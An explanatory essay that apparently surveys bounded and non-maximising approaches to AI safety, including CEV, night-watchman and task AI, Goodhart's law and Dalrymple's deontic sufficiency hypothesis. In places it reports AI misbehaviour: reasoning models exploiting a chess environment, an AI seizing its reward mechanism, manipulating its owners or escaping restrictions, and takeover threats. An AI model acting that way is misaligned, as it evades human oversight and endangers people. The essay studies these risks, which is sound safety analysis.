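# Existential safety without full value optimisation: bounded and non-maximising approaches to AI safety

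## What does it mean to seek existential safety without optimising all human values?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Existential safety is a state of the world in which the chance of such a catastrophe is very low. Many AI safety researchers think very powerful AI could either destroy that safety or help secure it, and they disagree about what the AI would need to know to help. One old answer is that it would need to know everything people value. Humans would work this out, or have the AI work it out, and the AI would then make the world as good as it could by those values. Other researchers would instead give the AI a short list of disasters to prevent, or limit how hard it pursues any goal, or both, and leave the rest of the future to people.

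Extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

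### An errand and its vocabulary

Most of the other terms come from decision theory and can be explained with a small errand. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. Suppose instead that a guest asks a household robot for it.

The robot has a *world model*, an explicit description of how the world responds to actions, which it uses to predict things like what the refrigerator probably contains and what happens to a glass when you let go of it. It has a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. For example, it pours juice if there is any, pours lemonade if there is only lemonade, and goes back to ask if there is neither. It may also have a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. Fresh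 orange juice might get 10, lemonade 6, nothing 0, and juice that poisons the guest minus 1,000.

A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score on its utility function. The expected score is the sum of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. If the robot's world model gives a 1 per cent chance that the juice is poisonous, pouring it has an expected score of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. The lemonade scores 6, so the robot brings lemonade. That choice seems sensible, but the scores leave out the carpet and the neighbour's lemon tree, and a powerful maximiser would sacrifice either for a slightly better chance of scoring 10.

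The errand can also go wrong in two ways. If the robot brings a drink the guest dislikes, she can send it back, but if it brings poison, nobody can correct the mistake. People who put existential safety first want to prevent mistakes that can't be corrected, and they are willing to accept many that can.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Full value optimisation* means having an AI maximise a complete specification of human values. The clearest example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

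The idea starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they would ask for if they knew more. For example, a guest asks for orange juice, not knowing that the refrigerator contains lemonade but no orange juice. She would have asked for lemonade had she known, so her *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for lemonade.

A CEV system would do this for all living humans, on questions much harder than drinks. It would start with a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain, and work out what that person would choose if they knew more, had thought longer, were more like the person they wish they were, and had developed in these ways together with other people. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants to kill someone he hates, but who also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The extrapolated version of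 this man would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include the killing.

The system would then estimate how far to trust each extrapolation. Yudkowsky provisionally called the possible problems "spread", "muddle" and "distance". Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who will want a banana only if they don't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

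The system then looks for agreement among the extrapolated wishes, which is the "coherent" part of CEV. Yudkowsky intended it to weigh how strong and clear preferences are, not just count them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. The system acts where wishes agree and otherwise leaves people alone. In Arbital's illustration, a CEV system would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object, but it would not impose a pizza topping, because people may never agree on the best one however long they reflect. Preventing something would also take less agreement than steering the world towards something specific. If human wishes proved too chaotic to read, an early version of the system should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

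Yudkowsky revised some of this within two days and said so in the essay. He came to see the rules about agreement as details that the extrapolation might overturn. CEV was meant to be an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity wants, and the answer might be a different AI or no AI.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an awkward fit for the picture of a maximiser with a fixed target. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the simple reading, which most later critics have in mind, where the extrapolation generates the AI's utility function. Yudkowsky resisted this reading in a June 2004 mailing-list post. He wrote that humanity's volition was the function that would decide what the AI's code should be, rather than something external for a separate AI to satisfy. On both readings, everything anyone cares about is in scope and the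 system acts on its answer across the whole future, which matters more here than the difference between them.

Yudkowsky thought that the obvious alternative, giving an AI a short list of good principles, would fail even if its developers had solved every technical problem. "Ten Commandments" make sense to listeners who already have human emotions and fill in the gaps without noticing. An AI lacks this background, so the same words may not affect it in the same way.

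He also had an argument that assumes the words do get through. Write what humans care about as a sum of many drives,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is an outcome and 245 stands in for "hundreds". A list of ten principles gives the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms:

V(x) = V₁(x) + V₂(x) + … + V₁₀(x).

The copies will be slightly inaccurate, so V₁ will sometimes differ from U₁. Much worse, the AI gives no weight to U₁₁ through U₂₄₅, and will give up any amount of them for a small gain on the first ten. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that protects people from harm by sacrificing their liberty. Making the list longer doesn't obviously help. Arbital mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which has 25 more items after life, health, pleasure and happiness, and is surely still incomplete.

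Whoever writes the list may also be wrong about what to value. Ancient Greeks with a superintelligence might have told it to promote glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky complained that everybody had their "Four Great Moral Principles" and nobody had planned for the possibility that they had chosen the wrong ones.

These are good arguments against having an AI maximise only a short list of values. They are weaker against giving an AI a list of prohibitions and having it otherwise leave people alone, because people can then look after U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ themselves. How much weaker depends on how the AI enforces the prohibitions, since an AI that puts preventing harm above everything else still takes away everyone's liberty.

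### Two ways of asking for less

Designers can therefore change two separate things. They can *specify less*, telling the robot only that it must never hand over anything poisonous and letting the guest pick her own drink. Or they can have it *pursue the goal less hard*, so that it still tries to please the guest but serves any drink she would be content with and stops after one glass.

Either change is possible without the other. A robot that only maximises the chance that nobody in the house is ever poisoned has a very short specification, but it also has a strong reason to lock everyone out of the kitchen. A robot that has a long and partly mistaken theory of the guest's tastes, but makes only a moderate effort to satisfy them, will bring some drinks the guest doesn't want and probably won't break anything.

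The same holds for actual proposals. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, takes up the question of what to do with a superintelligence if people do manage to align one. A *night-watchman AI* is a very capable AI whose only task is to prevent large-scale violence and catastrophe. That cuts the job down to a sliver of what people value, but the job description alone puts no ceiling on the effort. (Neyman learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about nearly the same idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.)

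The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested limiting how hard an AI pursues its goals, without restricting what it values. As Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises it, developers would teach AIs to be risk-averse in the way humans are, so that an AI with bad goals would take a guaranteed modest payment over a gamble on seizing the world. Such an AI could even be a maximiser, with a utility function that flattens out as its resources grow. It would still count as pursuing its goal less hard, because it would have little to gain from going further.

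*Task-directed AI* makes both changes. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. For example, if it is told to paint one car pink, its task is finished once that car is pink.

| | Pursued with no built-in limit | Pursued only so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing cut from the goal** | Coherent extrapolated volition | Risk-averse AI |
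| **A short list or a single task** | Night-watchman AI | Task-directed AI |

The top right cell fits least well, because a risk-averse AI may have any values, including a complete set of human ones.

### From limited tasks to a test for strategies

Much of this work descends from Yudkowsky's distinction between task-directed AI and a "Sovereign", Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. CEV is a plan for a Sovereign. The case for starting with tasks is partly that they are easier to describe. "Cure cancer", with all the side effects to avoid, is hard to specify, but plausibly not as hard as everything that matters. A task may also need only limited abilities. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Limited AGI* that designers could therefore decline to run a dangerous search at all, rather than having to make sure it returned the right answer. He also noted that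 more power helps with almost any task, so designers would have to counter the AI's reasons for acquiring it in many different places.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an AI that follows instructions would be much safer than a Sovereign. In a long exchange under Arbital's entry, he argued that an AI could hardly carry out instructions safely unless it could predict what its user would call a harm, and that an AI able to predict this could act on the predictions without waiting for orders. Yudkowsky replied that "avoid needless effects, and tell me about the large ones" is probably far easier to teach than the whole of human value. Neither man had a system on which to test his view. Yudkowsky put the chance that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build than an instruction-following AI at over 50 per cent, which is modest confidence for the founding intuition of a research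 programme.

By late 2017 the preference for limited tasks had become part of a staged plan. MIRI (2017) wanted humanity first to end the *acute risk period*, during which someone could cause an existential catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* uses the phrase more broadly, to include nuclear war. A stable period would follow, in which people could improve their judgement and solve the harder alignment problems before deciding on the long-run future. MIRI proposed this order because it thought irreversible decisions made in a hurry would probably be disastrous. CEV therefore became a later goal, which a project might attempt with its second AI.

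Yudkowsky also became less confident in the first AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called CEV far out of reach for a first attempt. He judged the alternative, an AI that accepts correction from people without sharing all their values, less hopeless but "still lethally unworkable".

In December 2022 the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple described the aim in a way that much of the later work on bounded AI has followed. He wanted to find the best strategy for building an AI system that helps people end the acute risk period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks of its own that are worse than the status quo. He contrasted this with two more familiar problems: aligning an AI with everything good and beautiful, and getting an AI to optimise the world for whatever its operators specify. He thought either might be a useful subproblem, but neither was the main problem.

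Dalrymple's standard judges a strategy only by how well it would get us through a dangerous period, compared with what would happen otherwise. A theory of value, by contrast, ranks possible futures. CEV has to do this, or find a procedure that does, because the AI will act on the ranking. Dalrymple's standard doesn't rank two futures that both come out of the dangerous period safely, such as one devoted to art and one devoted to prayer. In the household example, the robot has to keep everyone from being poisoned that evening, but the guests decide what to drink after that.

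The comparison with the status quo also makes the test relative. A plan with a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe is terrible by any absolute standard of safety, but it may pass if carrying on as before means a 20 per cent chance. Dalrymple added that a good strategy should be a strong Pareto improvement on the default for a coalition of roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter to AI's course. This means the plan should be better for every member of the coalition, judged by the preferences each would have if well informed. People with incompatible theories of value can therefore endorse the same plan for different reasons.

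The criterion still requires some value judgements. Someone has to decide which losses are bad enough to be catastrophic and what counts as ending the risk "ethically", which presumably excludes conquering the world. But these are far fewer judgements than CEV needs. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the separate claim that they are few enough to write down.

The criterion also does not commit anyone to a particular route, and Dalrymple has since changed his. From 2022 to 2025, his plans assumed that international coordination would get every developer with a dangerous amount of computing power to follow a safe method. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, he said he no longer thinks this is politically feasible. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad’s understanding*, by Vals and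 davidad, had discussed another route in January 2026. By July, Dalrymple expected ordinary AI development to lead to systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way, largely because language models learn much about human values from their training text. He still put the risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he called unacceptable.

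## Why not have an AI maximise a statement of human values?

Wanting to get through the acute risk period first is a reason to postpone full value optimisation. There is also an argument that it would be dangerous at any time, if the AI works from a statement of human values that people have written down or trained into it. The argument has three premises:

1. Any statement of human values that we can produce leaves out something that matters.
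2. Strong optimisation pushes whatever the statement leaves out to an extreme.
3. Advanced AI systems will optimise strongly.

If all three are true, an advanced AI that maximised our best statement of human values would be dangerous even if the statement were very good. Few people dispute that such statements are incomplete, but it is much less certain that advanced AI will optimise that strongly.

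### What a written statement leaves out

Even the values behind a shopping trip are hard to write down. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that someone buying an ordinary product may care about its sustainability, safety, beauty, price, reliability and bulk, and about whether the seller deserves support. A buyer who stopped at 24 criteria would still have to score every product on each one, then decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and whether the scores can be added at all. People also use many of their values without noticing, so they can't list them, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude food.

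People disagree about values, and *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that no single set of values exists for an AI to align with. Even one person's values may be inconsistent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which people's choices systematically break the rules that any utility function would have to obey.

Even if the statement were perfect, training might not make the AI follow it fully. The AI's neural network may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data include only some of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best possible network. Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained system almost never fully satisfies its objective, however well people have written it.

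### What optimisation does to the rest

Suppose a town has ten units of water to divide between crops and drinking, and people die if less than one unit goes to drinking. The AI in charge has a goal that mentions the harvest but not drinking water. If the AI maximises the harvest, it sends all ten units to the fields, because even the last unit of irrigation adds a little to its score, while a unit of drinking water adds nothing.

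*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of this. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's utility U(s) rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the only possible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Every attribute has a minimum value. The AI gets a *proxy*, a stand-in utility function that rises with each of J attributes and ignores the rest, where J < L. In the town, L is 2, J is 1, and C(s) is s₁ + s₂ − 10.

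Their first theorem is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proof is that if any unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. That would raise the AI's score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, or requires giving up more of everything else. The second is that some unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

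The damage may take a while to appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the system starts at 5 on each, total utility is 20. If none can go below zero, maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1. In their own simulation, which starts from a less efficient state, utility rises at first and only later falls, so a designer who checked early would see an improvement.

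Giving the town's AI a target instead of a quantity to maximise is not enough to make it safe. If it only has to send at least six of the ten units of water to the fields, it can send six or nine, and everyone lives. But sending all ten also meets the target and leaves none to drink. Safety then depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable options, which is the problem that quantilisers and aspirations address. With a prohibition, such as a rule that the AI must leave at least one unit for drinking, even a maximiser will send only nine to the fields. The person writing that rule has to know how much drinking water people need, but not how much wheat it is worth.

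### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. How badly the measure fails depends on the kind of error in it. Suppose a company hires whoever scores highest on a test, and the score is ability plus luck. If ability varies a lot and luck only a little, the top scorer will be very able, and testing more people helps. If luck is occasionally enormous, the top scorer out of a million candidates is probably just lucky.

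*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes these differences precise. With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the measure and the goal stop being correlated as optimisation increases. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. In the benign case, optimising the measure remains useful. Maier and colleagues think the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction that the proxy ignores. Nobody can check this directly, because measuring the error would require a complete statement of human values, which we don't have. For the same reason, nobody can work out in advance how much optimisation is too much, so Maier and colleagues want developers to stop well short of that point.

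How complete would a statement have to be? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to put a number on it. They start from a comparison between two robots. One acts at random, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random goal, so it rearranges the whole world into something that nobody wanted. In their model catastrophe comes from competence, and a proxy has to carry a lot of information about people's real preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise it:

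I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here r* is what people really want, r̂ is the proxy, and I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about r*. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Because p is usually tiny, the designers have to describe a great many fallbacks. For an AI that maintains a power grid's software, fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

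The basic theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the number stays huge if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But that condition seems wrong for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody dies" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable AI could almost always reach one of them. If safe outcomes come in groups like that, p is close to 1 and a much shorter statement might be enough, which is the hope behind short safety specifications.

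Marklund and colleagues also proved what they call Goldilocks' law. If some harmless-looking policies really are better than others, then however few bits of information the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some amount of optimisation with which the AI does better than one that knows nothing. A penalty for straying from a harmless default limits the amount of optimisation. The theorem shows that a good amount exists, but finding it in practice runs into the problem that Maier and colleagues describe.

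### From bad outcomes to extinction

An outcome can be worse than people wanted without being an existential catastrophe. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson use "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" to name the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true but set out a typical argument for it. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources. People depend on their environment, so enough disruption would kill everyone, and the AI might kill them sooner to stop them resisting.

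The argument's last step is that restrictions won't constrain a powerful enough AI. For example, a robot told by its owners to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade someone to run errands for it, build a second robot from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or manipulate its owners in a way nobody had foreseen.

Kovarik and colleagues use "goal" to mean anything that an AI can optimise, including a rule about its own conduct, so the hypothesis also covers short lists of prohibitions. But it concerns only goals optimised "to the extreme". It includes no estimate of how much optimisation would lead to extinction, and that amount may be impossible to achieve.

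Kovarik and colleagues also doubt that simple models can show whether maximising an imperfect statement of human values would cause extinction. A useful model would need an environment that the AI can take apart, and in which the things people care about are not predefined variables. It would also need something like other agents for the AI to work through, or restrictions that it can physically break. By this standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are good evidence about neglected goods but weak evidence about extinction, because their model treats drinking water as a variable and has no one for the AI to outwit.

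### The case for a complete statement

If a complete and correct statement of human values were available, maximising it would do more good than any of the cautious alternatives. Suppose the town's welfare is the harvest water multiplied by the drinking water. An AI that knows this allocates 5 units to each, for a welfare of 25. The target of at least six allows 24 at best, and the AI that maximises the harvest while leaving one unit to drink gets 9. Over the whole future of humanity, the difference could be enormous. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits its value. Much of the promise of superintelligence is that it could do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, and getting it to do them means rewarding it for outcomes.

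Yudkowsky's argument about the drives missing from a short list is closely related to the *fragility of value*, the idea that a future shaped by nearly all of our values, but missing an important one, could be almost worthless. This can be a reason to insist on a complete statement of values, or equally a reason not to have an AI optimise any statement, because nobody could be sure that it was complete. The first conclusion is right if every advanced AI will maximise something, but if designers can build capable AI that doesn't maximise, people may survive to notice any values they left out.

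An AI could also start with an incomplete statement, stay uncertain about it and keep learning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in theory. If people regularly replace the statement with one covering the attributes that currently matter most to them, they are sure to gain for as long as some attributes matter more than others. If the AI can also hold every unlisted attribute constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. But the first result requires an AI that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. Without the assumption about waste, switching the AI off immediately gives the best guarantee.

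Both results also depend on the AI letting people change its goal. Kovarik and colleagues point out that an AI that keeps learning from human feedback may in effect be maximising human approval over the long run, which is another proxy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst version, in which an AI seizes the mechanism that rewards it and then defends its control. The paper's alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Continued learning therefore works best while people can still correct the AI, which is also when an incomplete goal does the least harm.

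### Do capable agents have to maximise?

The traditional reason to expect strong optimisation is a *coherence argument*. Someone who prefers juice to lemonade, lemonade to water and water to juice will keep paying a penny for each swap until their money runs out. According to the argument, an agent that never wastes resources in this way must act as if it were maximising expected utility, and advanced AI will be such an agent. AI safety researchers have disagreed about this for years. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* index includes both Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" and Katja Grace's "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior".

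The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid waste or exploitation. The theorem usually cited, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It is not about waste or exploitation. One of the axioms, completeness, also rules out ordinary gaps in people's preferences. A woman may be unable to rank a year in Japan against a year with her grandchildren, even when ten dollars is added to the Japanese trip. She isn't indifferent between them, because then the ten dollars would have decided it.

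In principle, she could swap Japan plus ten dollars for the grandchildren, and then swap the grandchildren for Japan without the ten dollars. She can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule never makes her act against her preferences. So neither she nor an AI has to become a maximiser to stop losing money.

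Some defenders answer that "coherence theorem" is a loose name for many results, each linking the avoidance of some kind of waste to some kind of coherence. That is fair, but it doesn't prove that a coherent agent would be a dangerous maximiser. The formal definition of a maximiser is also very broad. A robot that stands in a corner all evening meets it, because the robot maximises a utility function that gives 1 to standing in the corner and 0 to everything else.

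Competition seems to me a stronger reason than coherence to expect maximisers.

Companies want AI that can finish long, open-ended jobs without supervision. Minai argues that even a robot waiter would need autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful, and that the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. A company that puts fewer limits on its AI may earn more, and can then buy more computing power than its cautious rivals. But customers pay for systems that do what they ask, and governments sometimes restrict profitable products. The Montreal Protocol, for example, committed countries to phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals before industry had replacements ready at scale. Advanced AI is worth far more than those chemicals, though, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging.

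Minai thinks the best we can get is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, though not necessarily optimal. That standard is sensible when the stakes are low, but it is too weak for existential safety, where a single exception could cause an existential catastrophe.

### Do language models maximise anything?

Developers use optimisation to train language models, but that doesn't mean the models themselves optimise. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, so it isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were optimising one.

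Heylighen argues that language models are not maximisers and could not usefully become maximisers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, and no computer could score them all. A language model instead picks plausible next words, and the many values implicit in human writing shape what is plausible. He says that a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production won't suggest using people as raw material.

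The calculation rules out perfect maximisation, but strong optimisation doesn't have to be perfect. By Heylighen's own figures, chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, yet programs that examine a minute fraction of them beat every human player. Plausibility is not a dependable safeguard either. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment.

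Other researchers have looked for utility functions in models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models have more decisive preferences with fewer cycles, and that a utility function fits their choices better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. But the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a consistent ranking of outcomes is poor evidence that a model will work to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

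Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the mistakes that models make. A model that goes wrong in the same way each time it repeats a task might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes are scattered is being incoherent. The effect of scale on incoherence varied between experiments, so they doubt that scale alone will eliminate it. They expect AI to cause occasional industrial accidents, and think it less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This weakens the argument from Goodhart's law. However, an accident with a powerful enough system could still be an existential catastrophe, and a better statement of values would do little to prevent it.

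A developer can also build a maximiser out of parts that don't maximise. Suppose a program uses a language model to generate a thousand plans, scores each one against a written list of values and carries out the highest-scoring one. The program is optimising for the list, even if the model has no goals. The developer chooses how many plans to generate, and the program would optimise harder with a million.

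## Can safety be specified apart from everything else people value?

A developer who scores plans against a written list could have the list cover only disasters. This works only if a list of disasters short enough to understand can also be enough to keep humanity safe. Dalrymple proposed in December 2022 that it can. He called this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions) in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early plan for using AI to end the acute risk period.

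### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is about finite courses of events in a world model, such as everything that happens on Earth over the next 30 years. A *feature* gives each course of events τ a number, f(τ), that is either zero or negative. Zero means that nothing of the kind the feature measures has gone wrong. According to the hypothesis, there are features f₁, …, fₙ that people can understand and that meet two conditions:

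1. If all the features are near zero, existential safety is very probable.
2. It is feasible to keep them all near zero, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

The two probabilities multiply. If an AI has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the features near zero, and the world is then 95 per cent likely to be existentially safe, the plan's overall chance of safety is at least 90 per cent. Because no feature can rise above zero, the AI gains nothing by increasing safety beyond that point, and it can't offset a shortfall on one feature with a surplus on another.

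Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report a comparison that Dalrymple uses. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Written as a feature, this is

f(τ) = min(0, 80 − L(τ)),

where L(τ) is the loudest level, in decibels, that the audience hears. A concert that peaks at 95 decibels scores −15. A string quartet at 70 scores 0, and so does silence, because the feature doesn't measure whether the music is any good.

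The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Doctors understand well how loud sound damages hearing, while an existential catastrophe could happen in many ways, some of which nobody has thought of. Musicians also aren't searching for a piece that deafens people at 79 decibels. An AI might not be looking for loopholes either, but Dalrymple's list would include some tasks to accomplish as well as harms to avoid, and an AI that searches hard for ways to accomplish a task may well find a harmful plan that nobody thought to forbid.

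### Between CEV and bare survival

Dalrymple looks for his features between two extremes:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

Q is a property that a course of events either has or lacks, such as having every feature near zero. It requires far less than CEV, which is the full satisfaction of humanity's extrapolated wishes. Each arrow means that whatever satisfies the left side also satisfies the right side, so any future that satisfied CEV would have Q, and no future in which everyone has been killed would have it.

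A rule can easily break the left-hand arrow. A ban on pushing blades through people's skin would prevent many murders but also stop surgery, which CEV would surely allow. Dalrymple himself gives the surgery example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), where an overzealous protector won't let a surgeon cut out a tumour even though the patient has agreed.

The right-hand arrow sets too weak a requirement. "At least a thousand people survive" fits between the two extremes, but a tyrant who kept only a thousand prisoners alive would satisfy it. Existential safety also requires that humanity keep its prospects, so Q has to rule out much more than killing everyone. In the discussion under his 2022 proposal, Dalrymple described a Q that would limit some of the worst things and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before.

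Q could still leave out a great deal. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expected a specification based on boundaries around people to cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the body. Cancer kills millions of people but doesn't threaten humanity's survival, so a safety specification can reasonably omit it, even though the omission would be a serious flaw in a theory of value.

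### Four claims in one

The hypothesis combines four claims: that suitable features exist, that people can understand them, that an AI can meet them, and that meeting them is enough.

It is almost trivial to show that a feature capturing existential safety exists, because we can define one that is 0 if a course of events leads to existential safety and −1 if it doesn't. But nobody knows how to calculate that feature. The more interesting claim is that some suitable features are ones people can understand. Dalrymple's optimism about this came largely from work by the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, the interfaces that separate living things from their surroundings. He hoped that a boundary is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it reflects how the world is organised. Even so, it is difficult to assess permanent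 outcomes from finite courses of events. A tyranny that lasts 30 years and one that lasts forever may look the same for the first 30 years, so some feature has to detect in advance that a tyranny will be permanent.

People may struggle to understand the features once they are written formally. One commenter on Dalrymple's proposal objected that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and suggested relying on their informal judgement instead. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that laws have done much to reduce bad behaviour by drawing clear lines. He also said that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code.

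Neither example is very reassuring, because legislatures amend laws after somebody finds a loophole and engineers fix bugs after a product is in use. Reviewers are also probably better at spotting a mistake in a line than at noticing a missing line. Dalrymple's plan therefore includes AI systems that search for futures that satisfy the current list but that people would hate. This should help, but only with futures that people recognise as bad from a description.

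Some boundaries are hard to define. A commenter on the 2024 discussion asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin one person may expose another to, given that everybody breathes out carbon dioxide. Humanity will survive any answer to most of these questions, but people living under an AI that enforces the answers will care about them very much, so even a minimal specification can't avoid moral controversy entirely.

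Feasibility is hard to achieve because rules conflict. Kolly and Segerie give "don't increase anyone's probability of dying" and "don't hurt anyone physically" as sample rules, and expect such rules to conflict most of the time, so that the people represented would have to bargain over them. Taken literally, the first rule forbids sending an ambulance, because it might hit a pedestrian. The philosopher William D'Alessandro discusses this problem in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). If an AI may do nothing that has any chance of causing serious harm, it can't act. If it may take risks below some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. An AI that has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction needs to know which is worse. Dalrymple's features solve that part of the problem because they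 come in degrees, so an AI can rank −1,000 above −8 billion.

Each rule that developers add makes the list more likely to be enough for safety, but also harder to understand and to meet. Adding rules indefinitely would lead back to a complete statement of human values. The hypothesis is that a list short of that can be both sufficient and workable.

### Five threats and a sample list

To see how long the list might have to be, start with a short one, made from rules that Dalrymple, Kolly and Segerie have suggested:

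- Nobody's chance of dying rises by more than a tiny amount.
- Nobody suffers a physical injury that they haven't consented to risk.
- Everyone has the resources to live at least as well as before.
- Everyone has clean air and water.

Dalrymple's *AI Neorealism* (2022) describes five ways AI could cause a catastrophe that life from Earth never recovers from. Suppose for now that the sample list covers harm from any source, and that an AI enforces it perfectly.

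| Threat | How it would happen | What the sample list permits |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An AI helps a person or group destroy the world, or take it over and lock in their values | A takeover that injures and impoverishes nobody |
| Power-seeking | An AI destroys the world or takes it over on its own account, using advanced means of force | A takeover by threats that it never has to carry out |
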